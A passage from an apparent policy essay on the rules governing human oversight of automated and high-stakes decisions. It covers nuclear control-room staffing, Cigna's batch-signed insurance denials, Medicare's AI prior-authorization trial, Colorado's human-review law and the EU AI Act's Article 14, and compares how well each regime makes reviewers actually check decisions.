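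They did not permanently solve the problem of sleeping staff. In 2007 security guards at the same station slept on duty, and a colleague filmed them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* says the NRC reacted much more mildly that time, for no apparent reason. In both cases the evidence came from someone inside the plant. The NRC did not write limits on working hours into its regulations until 2008, although its *Task HF1*, a shift-staffing project that followed Three Mile Island, had listed overtime and shift length as things to consider.

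### How a smaller crew wins approval

A fixed table suits reactors that are much alike and change slowly, the conditions under which Coglianese and Lazer expect prescribed actions to work. NuScale Power, an American company, designs a different kind of station, with small reactors called modules. Its first design put up to 12 of them under one control room, but the table stops at three reactors. Read literally, the rule requiring a licensed person at the controls of each fuelled reactor would put 12 people in the room plus a senior operator. Keeping 13 people there around the clock would take about 55 full-time staff.

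A company can ask the NRC to exempt it from the required staffing numbers. Under NRC guidance, reviewers check whether the staffing plan and its supporting analysis justify the request. The company first works out what operators would have to do in each kind of event and how much they would have to do at once. It then runs crews through demanding events on a simulator while observers judge whether the crews keep the plant safe.

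According to Nuclear Engineering International, NuScale first proposed six licensed operators for 12 modules and tested that staffing level in August 2016. It wrote three scenarios around the events with the highest workload, the greatest potential to affect safety and the highest risk. These events included accidents that the plant's design must withstand, more extreme accidents, and disturbances in several modules at once. Two crews independently worked through all three scenarios while licensed operators and human factors engineers watched. The tests took two weeks, and the NRC audited one of them. A further round of tests on the whole control room followed.

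Two crews each ran three scenarios, and six runs are little evidence on their own. If crews had a one-in-five chance of failing each run, they would still pass all six about a quarter of the time. The crews also knew they were being tested, so the trial could not show how they would behave after months of uneventful night shifts.

After reviewing early results for the crew of six, NuScale proposed a crew of two senior operators and one operator to run up to 12 modules, according to the NRC. The company also wanted to drop the shift technical advisor, the engineer added after Three Mile Island. It argued that its control room had better displays, that its reactors relied less on operators' actions, and that senior operators had better qualifications than in 1979. NRC staff agreed that a NuScale plant could run safely without the advisor, citing a simulator test of the crew, an analysis of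 the operators' tasks and features of the design.

Three people may therefore run 12 small reactors, while a single conventional reactor needs four licensed people on site. The smaller crew is easier to justify because NuScale designed its modules to shut down and cool themselves without human help. The safety argument relies mostly on this design, and the simulator test checks that the crew can do the remaining work. No NuScale plant is operating yet, so there are no records from real shifts to compare with the simulator results.

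The approval is also specific to one design. NuScale's newer model, the US460, has larger modules and, according to Power Magazine, allows up to six per plant. The company had not finished designing the control room when the NRC reviewed the model. The NRC's staff accepted the design process and left it to later tests and inspections to show that operators can keep the plant safe.

### Part 53 and crews without a table

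In 2026 the NRC made this kind of exemption an ordinary route to a licence. On 30 March it published Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors. The rules are optional and took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. A company can still apply under the older rules and their table.

The final text of Part 53, in the eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, requires a company to write a staffing plan rather than follow a staffing table. If the plant depends on operators to deal with accidents, the plan must explain, using human factors analysis, how the proposed numbers, positions and qualifications will be enough to maintain the plant's safety functions in every mode of operation. The NRC has to approve the plan before it grants an operating licence.

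The rule has a separate category, "self-reliant-mitigation", for plants that can cope with accidents without operators' help. Such a plant needs enough people to monitor its fuelled reactors continually and ensure that someone is always responsible for them. These people hold a general licence, which the regulation itself grants to those who complete the company's training and examinations. The NRC approves the programme but does not license each person.

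The company must also state which safety functions it gives to people, to automation, or to physical features that work without either. An AI law could usefully copy this requirement, since many human oversight arrangements never specify what the human is supposed to catch. Other requirements respond to the Three Mile Island accident. Displays must show directly whether a safety valve is open or closed, and licensed operators must be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are. An engineer or someone with a comparable degree must be available to help the shift, but the text does not require that person to be on site.

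The weak point is the phrase "human factors engineering analyses and assessments". It doesn't expressly require a company to put a crew through simulated accidents, as NuScale did, so how much a company has to prove depends on the NRC's guidance and how much evidence its reviewers demand. The reviewers will also be judging a case written by a company with a financial interest in smaller crews.

The NRC's reviewers are busy with an overhaul of the agency's regulations, which a 2025 executive order required. In *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, Hale (2026) reports that one proposal would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff at existing plants as well as new ones. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the planned date for the final version. Meanwhile, the staffing table stays in force. A letter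 published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counts 27 rulemakings under the order and asks whether the NRC has assessed their combined effect on safety and independent oversight. That question matters more under Part 53 than under the table, because an inspector can check that four people are present without much support from headquarters, but judging whether three people can handle an accident takes specialists and time.

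### Examining the overseers of AI

The nuclear rules show that a regulator can require a named role and also test whether the people in it can do the job. The same method would work for the loan-screening bank, which could slip files with known errors into the credit officers' queue, such as the system's refusals of applicants who repaid earlier loans, and count how many the officers catch and reverse. This would measure noticing and correcting, the last two parts of the yardstick. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images.

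Hidden tests on ordinary working days would also avoid a weakness of the simulator, because an officer who doesn't know which files are tests can't save her attention for them. If Peach Bottom's owner had run small unannounced drills at 3 a.m., it might have discovered months earlier that operators were sleeping.

Testing is harder for AI in other ways. A nuclear control room changes slowly, so a simulator stays accurate for years. A new version of an AI model can make different mistakes, which officers who were good at catching the old ones may miss, so the bank would have to repeat the test after every significant update. The bank can also insert only the errors that someone has thought of, and the accident at Three Mile Island began with a combination of events that the crew's training had not covered.

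Companies that run nuclear plants pay for simulators, training and repeated examinations, and much of the NRC's budget comes from the fees it charges them. A station that sells electricity for decades can afford this, but it would be unreasonable to expect the same of a shop that uses AI to sort job applications. A legislator could reserve examinations for people who oversee the systems whose mistakes are most harmful and use cheaper hidden tests elsewhere, including to show that oversight is effective under the EU's AI Act.

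The NRC needed a tip to discover the problem, even with examinations, resident inspectors and a fixed crew. An AI law that copies the nuclear rules should therefore protect employees who report that reviewers have stopped reading the files.

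## Doctors' sign-off on automated health insurance denials

In many American states, an insurer needs a doctor's decision before it can refuse to pay for treatment as medically unnecessary. California's rule predates the current worry about AI. As set out in the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), ordinary staff may approve a request, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny or reduce it. The letter to the patient's doctor must give the name and direct phone number of the person responsible for the decision.

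The law requires a doctor's review only where an error could hurt the patient. If a clerk wrongly approves a scan, the insurer loses money, and no doctor has to correct the mistake.

### Sixty thousand denials a month

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and a blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna, the insurer that managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was "not medically necessary". One of Cigna's medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims, signed the denial letter. That doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, according to internal records that the non-profit newsroom ProPublica examined with The Capitol Forum for a 2023 investigation.

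The system behind those denials was PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna had drawn up a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses that justified each one. When a bill arrived, software checked its procedure and diagnosis codes against the list. If the pair was on the list, Cigna paid. Otherwise, the claim went to a medical director as a denial ready for signature. The directors signed in batches without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

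Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Three of the doctors made at least 264,000 denials early that year. The table shows how long 60,000 denials a month would take one doctor at different speeds, assuming 160 working hours in a month.

| Time per claim | Hours a month | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
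| 1.2 seconds | 20 | About an eighth of one |
| 30 seconds | 500 | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 5,000 | 31 |

A doctor working around the clock and spending five minutes on each claim would need almost seven months to review one month's denials. Five minutes is also little time if the doctor has to find and read the patient's history.

Before PxDx, a nurse screened doubtful claims and a medical director reviewed them. Former executives said that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay small bills. The requirement for a doctor's sign-off had therefore protected patients partly by making denials expensive, regardless of how well the doctors spotted mistakes. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It had been paying for all of these tests without review, and it estimated that the change would let it deny 17,800 claims a year and save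 $2.4 million. Cigna added the test. The estimated savings were about $135 per denial, which would not have covered the cost of the old process.

Every wrong denial reached a doctor who had the power to change it, but the doctor had almost no chance of noticing the error because the screen didn't show the patient's record. Former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic facts such as the patient's sex.

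When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor had his records but still upheld the refusal because they showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the blood test.

### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna called the reporting biased. It says on its website that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost services, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. According to Cigna, the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. A doctor's office can resubmit a rejected claim with a corrected code, and doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't bill the patient for a refused test. Cigna also says that the savings go to the employers who fund the plans and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. It says the software only sorts codes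 and doesn't use AI.

Much of this automation is reasonable. If the 300,000 denials were 6% of the total, the software checked about 5 million claims in two months, and no insurer would have doctors read that many bills for cheap tests. Many mismatches are presumably typing errors, which a clerk can fix as well as a doctor. But Cigna rejected these claims on medical grounds, which were supposed to require a doctor's judgement. Its website says its medical directors "review the claims where codes don't match", which is hard to reconcile with 1.2 seconds per claim.

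In court, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether services were medically necessary. Whether software counts as AI matters little here, because a list of codes and a neural network both leave the doctor with nothing on screen to review.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept that promise because doctors used PxDx. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the reading that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", finding that it conflicts with the plain language of the plans. The European Court of Justice took a similar view of human decisions that rely heavily on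 a Schufa credit score.

The ruling is narrow, partly because the judge had to assume at that stage that most of the patients' allegations were true. It also rests on the wording of these plans, which an insurer could rewrite. The patients' claims for the unpaid benefits failed because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six, including the lead plaintiff, could not challenge PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that their claims had never gone through it.

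No court has yet decided whether Cigna broke the law. In August 2026 lawyers for both sides, Morbey and Nicholson (2026), in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines*, reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that witnesses would testify once for both this case and a similar one in Connecticut. They proposed March 2027 as the end of arguments over whether the patients may sue on behalf of everyone affected. The trial date is 30 November 2027, more than four years after the patients sued.

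### What California added

SB 1120, in force since January 2025, keeps the old rule and covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer cannot avoid the rule by arguing that its system is only a list. It also covers reviews after treatment, which is when PxDx operated.

The law's most useful addition is its description of what the doctor has to do. The older text specifies who may deny a request, and the new text requires that person to decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where it applies, and the individual circumstances. Signing a batch of denials without opening the files would satisfy a careless reading of the old rule, but not the new one. The law also requires the software to use the patient's own clinical information where applicable, and prohibits it from relying only on data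 about groups or from itself denying, delaying or modifying care on medical grounds.

The law also gives inspectors more to check. The insurer must keep the tool open to state audit, describe the tool's use and oversight in its written procedures, and periodically review its performance and outcomes. The state checks compliance during its regular on-site surveys of health plans and can impose penalties. An outcome duty requires that the tool not "directly or indirectly cause harm" to the patient, but the law sets no measure or threshold for harm.

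The law doesn't specify how long a review should take or what would prove that one happened. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) doesn't either. Its five pages mostly restate the statute and link it to federal rules against discrimination.

Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed similar laws in 2025, so at least five states had one by the start of 2026. Nebraska's law bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial, a wording that a doctor's click might satisfy. State insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which the federal Department of Labor oversees.

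There is little public record of enforcement. After the first article, ProPublica reported that regulators in several states wanted to examine Cigna more closely, that a congressional committee had asked for the company's legal memos, and that two organizations that accredit insurers had opened investigations. But the patients' own challenge to batch signing has gone further in public than any other.

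### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has traditionally paid for most procedures without requiring doctors to get approval first. In January 2026 it began a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. More than a dozen procedures there now need advance approval. A private technology company handles the requests in each state and may use AI to do so. According to the Federal Register notice (2025), earlier schemes of this kind significantly reduced spending on the services they covered.

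Under WISeR, a human clinician must review every denial, as Hanson explains in the Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. This role rule is much the same as California's, but WISeR also gives companies a financial incentive to refuse requests. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, pays them for requests they refuse. CMS says it bases the payment on what Medicare usually spends on the procedure in that region. If, to use invented figures, that amount is $5,000 and the company's share is 10%, the company earns $500 for a refusal that stands and nothing for an approval.

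CMS has tried to limit the damage through its payment rules. According to the National Law Review, a company gets nothing if the doctor resubmits the request and wins approval within 120 days, and CMS takes the money back after a successful appeal and adjusts payments each year for quality. These protections depend on somebody contesting the refusal. They should work better here than they would have at Cigna, because a surgeon who stands to lose a fee is more likely to contest a refusal than a patient with a $350 bill, but they don't help a patient who gives up on the treatment.

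Early figures suggest that the doctors do not simply rubber-stamp the initial refusals. *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, from Georgetown University's Center on Health Insurance Reforms, cites Washington Post reporting that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first and 84% after physicians reviewed the refusals. The doctors therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests initially refused, or 58%.

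The same figures reflect badly on the first stage, because most of the requests it stopped should have been approved, or at least were approved once someone had reviewed them properly or the paperwork was complete. The remaining 16% refusal rate is in line with those of private insurers. Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* reports 2025 denial rates of 12% for private Medicare plans and 18% for public marketplace plans, though for a different mix of treatments.

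Delay has been the more prominent complaint. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, found doctors and patients who called the trial "horrendous". According to Hanson, CMS sent letters in the first three months confronting four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. The letters became public in October because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had sued for them. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, writes for the group that an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages shows widespread delays and denials and includes reports of harm to patients. CMS's own letters are harder to dismiss than the group's account, because the group opposes much of what WISeR does and reports of harm can't show how common harm is.

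Requiring a clinician to sign denials does not help when a request is delayed or dismissed. A request can sit in a queue for weeks without being refused, or the company can dismiss it, which CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) lists as a separate type of decision. In June, Rep. DelBene's office (2026) wrote to CMS asking for decision times, dismissals and appeal rates in each state, which would be better evidence of how requests are handled than the signature rule. In July, the Senate voted along party lines against ending the WISeR pilot, as Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

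### Making the signature count

A cap on how many denials one doctor may sign in a day would be harder to evade than a minimum time per claim, since a doctor can leave a file open without reading it. At five minutes per denial, the cap for an eight-hour day would be 96. It would also be easy to inspect. Cigna already sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had handled, and a regulator who asked for it would have found the problem years before journalists did.

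The reviewing doctor also needs the patient's record, and the system should log whether she opened it. For a $100 test, the treating doctor's office may spend more than $100 sending the notes. An insurer that finds this cost absurd could pay the claim instead, as Cigna used to.

Appeals show whether denials were right only for the patients who appeal. In the Medicare plans that Cigna sells, patients challenged about one denial in five and won about 80% of the time, according to a committee chair's letter that ProPublica quoted. For PxDx, Cigna expected only 5% to appeal. If they had won 80% of the time, 300,000 denials would have produced 15,000 appeals and 12,000 reversals, leaving 285,000 denials uncontested. If just one in ten of those was wrong, the appeals process would have missed more than twice as many errors as it corrected. If a regulator judged insurers on their overturn rates,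 an insurer could also improve its rate by settling strong cases early or making appeals more tedious.

A random sample avoids this. An outside doctor could take 400 of a month's 60,000 denials, whether or not the patient had appealed, and decide each one again from the full record. That would estimate the share of wrong denials to within about five percentage points. At an hour a case, the review would take 400 hours, while spending five minutes on every denial would take 5,000. This is like the bank lending to some of the people it would have refused, but much cheaper, because the records already exist. A regulator could then set a maximum error rate and care less about who signed each denial.

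Sampling would also make it easier to pay WISeR's companies sensibly. CMS could pay a flat fee for each request and deduct money for wrong approvals and wrong refusals. Without the deductions, the flat fee would encourage companies to approve everything, because only refusals need a clinician, which makes approvals faster.

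## Colorado's change from a duty of care to human review

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American state law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It would have required companies to take reasonable care that their systems did not discriminate. Two years later, before that law took effect, the legislature replaced it with one that lets people who are turned down ask for a human review. The new act applies from 1 January 2027. It requires a reviewer only when somebody asks, whereas California requires a doctor for every medical denial.

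### The act that never took effect

The 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, covered developers of AI systems and "deployers", the businesses that use them. Both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This included unlawful differences in results as well as in treatment. An employer using an AI hiring tool had to run a risk management programme, assess the tool's impact at least once a year, check yearly whether the tool was discriminating, and tell the attorney general if it was.

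The duty of care was a vague outcome duty with a management-based rule attached. It set no figure like the imaginary bank's 2% ceiling on wrongful refusals. A company that followed the required steps was legally presumed to have taken reasonable care, so its paperwork could help it in court even if the tool still discriminated. The act already included an appeal with human review, where technically feasible.

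When Governor Jared Polis signed the act, he urged legislators to reconsider it, partly because it regulated results regardless of intent. Businesses also disliked it. In *Colorado Recalibrates AI Compliance Rules*, Imbrogno and Rojas, two lawyers writing for mortgage companies, call its obligations "broad and ambiguous". The legislature postponed the act's start date from February to June 2026.

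In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the act, and the US Justice Department filed its own complaint. On 27 April a federal court blocked enforcement, according to KPA's *Colorado workplace compliance news resources*. Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

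The law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* lists what the legislature dropped, including the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments. Companies also no longer have to report risks of discrimination to the attorney general, according to Mondaq's *Colorado enacts new ADMT law replacing Colorado AI Act*.

KPA expected the new act to leave the lawsuit with no practical effect. But in December the recruiting consultant Staney (2026) reported in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the court order still suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Companies may therefore have duties from January that the attorney general cannot yet enforce.

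### What a rejected applicant can ask for

The new act applies when a system's output "materially influences" an important decision about someone's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. The bill's first version, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), defines this as being more than a trivial factor and affecting the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

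An employer that uses such a tool must tell applicants about it beforehand, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against an applicant, the employer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what role the tool played. The applicant can then have factual errors in her data corrected, such as a record of two years of experience instead of twelve, but she has no right to correct the score itself.

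She can also ask for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The bill requires a reviewer who:

- has authority to approve, change or override the decision
- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available
- has training in conducting such reviews
- does not default to the system's output
- has enough information to understand the tool's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind its output.

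The authority, evidence and information give the reviewer the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues call for, and an inspector can check from documents whether she has them. It is harder to establish whether she defaults to the output, since she may confirm every decision either because she agrees with a good tool or because she never questions it.

The attorney general's August draft of the implementing rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, added requirements for human review. Where feasible, the reviewer had to be someone other than the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. Managers could not steer the reviewer, and the company had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. The reviewer had to give reasons specific to the evidence, and the company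 had to keep a written justification and timestamps, which would reveal reviews as fast as Cigna's.

The draft also barred AI from assisting in the review, and Staney reports that the adopted rules keep this ban. The employer must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. Because the employer can take 30 days to send the explanation, an applicant might wait two and a half months, and the job will probably have been filled by then. The August draft required companies to put the adverse decision on hold during the review "where possible", and delaying an eviction is easier than holding a job open.

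Only the attorney general can enforce the act. A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if a fix seems possible. This grace period does not apply to companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly. The act gives rejected applicants no new right to sue, but they can still sue under existing discrimination law.

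### When a company can refuse a review

The phrase "commercially reasonable" could have made the right to human review ineffective, since a company can nearly always argue that reviewing costs more than not reviewing. The August draft listed seven factors to weigh, including the harm to the person, whether it is reversible, the company's size and the cost of the review. It required the company to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable, and presumed that a review was reasonable where someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules also specify when companies can decline a review.

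One example in the draft shows how little a review can involve. A shop's system refuses a customer a store credit card, and she asks for a review. The reviewer may confirm only that the system worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, without examining the underlying evidence. Under the same approach, a reviewer at the loan-screening bank could confirm a refusal without asking whether people with that score usually repay. The reviewer would catch a malfunction but not a badly chosen threshold, even if the threshold caused most of the bank's wrongful refusals.

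### The presumption that a score mattered

A company could avoid all these duties by saying that its recruiter makes the decision and that the tool's score is only one of many things she considers. If the score has no material influence, the act does not apply, and the company owes nobody an explanation or a review.

The attorney general's rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, make that argument harder. As Staney quotes them, they presume material influence when a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the company reviews it before or during the decision. If a recruiter has seen the score, the company has to show that the decision was independent.

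Several kinds of evidence count towards rebutting the presumption:

- the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the tool's output
- she had the time reasonably necessary for that review
- she had the authority to conduct it and the expertise to understand the subject
- the company made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reads work samples, interviews the candidates and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but she can probably rebut it if she has evidence of her own review. If she instead hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, she cannot rebut the presumption. The law firm Fisher Phillips reached the same view of the ranked-list case under the August draft in *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and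 employment decisions*. That draft offered two alternative tests, and the second would let more companies escape, according to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026).

The presumption requires the company to prove that its reviewer thought about the decision. Normally a regulator has to prove that the reviewer did not, which is almost impossible without records like Cigna's. A doctor who signed denials in batches, for example, could not show that he had taken the time reasonably necessary. However, the bill largely exempts health insurers from the act.

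Colorado's reversed burden of proof is easier to defend than the one Parliament dropped from the British senior managers' regime, because failing to meet it has milder consequences. A Colorado company that fails to rebut the presumption only has to send notices and offer reviews, as the act intends, while a British manager would have faced personal liability.

For the same reason, the presumption may do little to improve the first decision. Suppose 4,000 people apply to a company and its tool recommends 400 for interview. To rebut the presumption for everyone, recruiters would have to assess all 4,000 applications properly. At five minutes each, that would take 333 hours, much of the work the company bought the tool to avoid. It would take less time to concede that the tool influenced the decisions, email an explanation to the 3,600 people rejected, and review the few cases where someone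 asks. If 2% ask and each review takes an hour, the reviews would take 72 hours.

Companies are more likely to rebut the presumption for the final choice among a few interviewed candidates, where they already have notes. The rule would then encourage them to keep better records of reviews they mostly do already.

A company is also the first to judge whether it has rebutted the presumption. If it wrongly decides that it has, its applicants receive no explanation and may never learn that a tool scored them, so they have no reason to complain. The attorney general would have to find the company some other way.

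Good evidence of independent review doesn't guarantee a good decision either. A company might rebut the presumption and still discriminate if its reviewers are like the professionals in the European Commission's experiment, who deferred to a biased AI.

### One employer under both acts

Suppose the 4,000 applicants are 2,000 men and 2,000 equally qualified women, and the tool marks people down for employment gaps, which more of the women have. It recommends 240 men and 160 women. An unbiased tool would have recommended about 200 of each, so roughly 40 women lose an interview because of the bias.

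The tool selects 12% of the men and 8% of the women, a gap that anyone can see by counting its recommendations by sex. The 2024 act required the employer to assess the risk of discrimination, check the tool's results every year and report any discrimination it found. An employer that did this honestly would have found the pattern within about a year, and perhaps before the tool made any real decisions.

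The new act does not require anyone to count how many women and men are rejected. If 2% of the rejected applicants ask for a review, about 37 women and 35 men will do so, which looks balanced. On average, those women would include fewer than one of the 40 who lost an interview because of the bias. The reviewer also sees one file at a time, and might reasonably conclude in each case that a gap in employment is a minor weakness.

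| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's main duty | Take reasonable care that the tool does not discriminate | Give notice, explain rejections, correct data, review on request |
| Who starts a check | The employer, at least yearly | A rejected applicant |
| What the check covers | The tool's effects on groups of applicants | One applicant's rejection |
| What the employer has to show | That it followed the required steps, to gain a presumption of reasonable care | That a person decided independently, to stay outside the act, or that a review is not commercially reasonable |
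| What the attorney general has to show | That the employer did not take reasonable care despite those steps | That it failed to give a required notice, explanation, correction or review |

The new act does give each rejected woman a useful explanation. The August draft required the explanation to state the principal reasons specifically, so citing "internal standards" would not be enough. If hundreds of women receive letters that mention employment gaps, a lawyer or journalist might collect enough of them to suspect a pattern. The draft also directed developers to explain, where appropriate, how to monitor a tool using aggregate data. An employer could follow those instructions and find the bias, but it has less legal reason to do so than under the 2024 act.

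Discrimination remains illegal, and the bill divides liability between the developer and the employer in proportion to their fault. It also voids contracts that shift liability for a company's own discriminatory conduct to the other party. These provisions matter only after someone notices the discrimination.

The comparison makes the 2024 act look somewhat better than it should, since no company ever had to comply with it. An employer could have hired a consultant to write an assessment that left out unfavorable numbers, and the presumption of reasonable care would have given it a reason to do so. The new act's duties are narrower, but compliance is harder to fake because applicants can tell whether they received an explanation.

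### The arguments for and against

Most of the employer's duties under Colorado's new act begin when a person receives a bad decision. In that sense, PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is right to describe the act as shifting attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes. But the act does not impose an outcome duty, because it sets no acceptable rate of bad decisions and does not require the employer to measure the rate.

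Only seven legislators across the two chambers voted against the change on final passage. The bill left much to the attorney general, on the ground that useful explanations differ between fields such as education and lending.

Industry sought a narrower law and then narrower rules. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) asked for a threshold closer to the one in California's privacy regulations, which cover a tool only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that the draft rules' presumption of material influence should be narrowed to match the statute. This objection is legally weak because the bill expressly allows the attorney general to define material influence using presumptions.

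Crenshaw's complaint about timing is stronger. The attorney general adopted the rules only six weeks before they were due to apply, without having published a cost estimate. The office promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but that promise isn't binding. The Chamber wanted at least a year's delay or, failing that, staged deadlines with human review among the first duties to apply.

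The lenders' association AFSA (2026) reported one member's estimate that complying for a single kind of employment decision, made 10 to 15 times a year, would take four to six months of work and more than $200,000. That is at least $13,000 per decision in the first year. Most of this is presumably a one-off cost, and the estimate comes from a company with a reason to make the rules look expensive. Still, a company that makes 12 such decisions a year could stop using the tool for them, which would cost less and take the company outside the act.

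The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which campaigns on children's use of technology, urged the attorney general in October to strengthen the rules. The adopted rules kept the presumption businesses had objected to. The attorney general could not have restored the 2024 act's general duty of care through rules written under the new act.

### California's two approaches

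California regulates the same kinds of decision under its privacy law, in regulations that also apply from 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a tool falls outside them if a human reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. These factors resemble Colorado's rebuttal evidence, but Colorado presumes that its act applies once a decision-maker has seen the score, and the company must prove otherwise. Colorado's act also has no general exemption for small companies, while California's regulations apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as revenue of about $28 million.

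California has gone further for people already in a job. SB 947, signed in September 2026, requires a person to corroborate certain automated decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. The worker doesn't have to know about the system or ask for a review, so the rule also protects people who would never complain. The check is manageable because a company dismisses far fewer people than it rejects as applicants, and it should already have work records for the reviewer to consult.

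The wording encourages the confirmation bias that Leveson saw in safety cases, because almost any employee's file contains a late arrival or missed target that would corroborate a dismissal. Colorado's reviewer has the more open task of reconsidering the decision, but the review starts only after the dismissal and at the worker's request.

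## The EU AI Act's requirement of effective human oversight

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, splits the duty of human oversight between two parties. The provider, which develops or supplies an AI system, has an outcome duty to ensure that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, which uses the system in its own work, must appoint competent people to oversee it. Both duties cover only "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, medicine, policing and lending. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties. The imaginary bank's loan-screening system would count as high-risk, and if the bank had built it, the bank would be both provider and deployer.

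### What the provider must achieve

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Catching these remaining risks is easier than making a bad system safe.

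A provider can build safeguards into the system, tell the deployer which measures to put in place, or do both. Either way, the overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
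- stop the system safely.

Most of this matches the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary. The item on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because people can be aware of the tendency without resisting it. A credit officer may complete an hour's training on automation bias and still approve whatever the system recommends.

Article 14 sets no measure of effectiveness. It doesn't specify what share of errors the overseers must catch, and it has nothing like the offshore industry's ALARP test for when a company has done enough. A provider and a regulator could disagree about whether anyone can effectively oversee a loan system, with no agreed way to settle the question.

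The article also leaves open how far the overseer takes part in the decision. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, separate three arrangements that lawyers tend to lump together. At the bank, an officer might only be able to accept or block a recommendation, she might choose between several options the system has prepared, or she might go back and forth with it, asking for more documents and changing its assumptions. Chiodo and colleagues think the third arrangement gives people the most chances to notice problems but makes it harder to work out afterwards who was responsible for a bad result.

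### Whom the deployer must appoint

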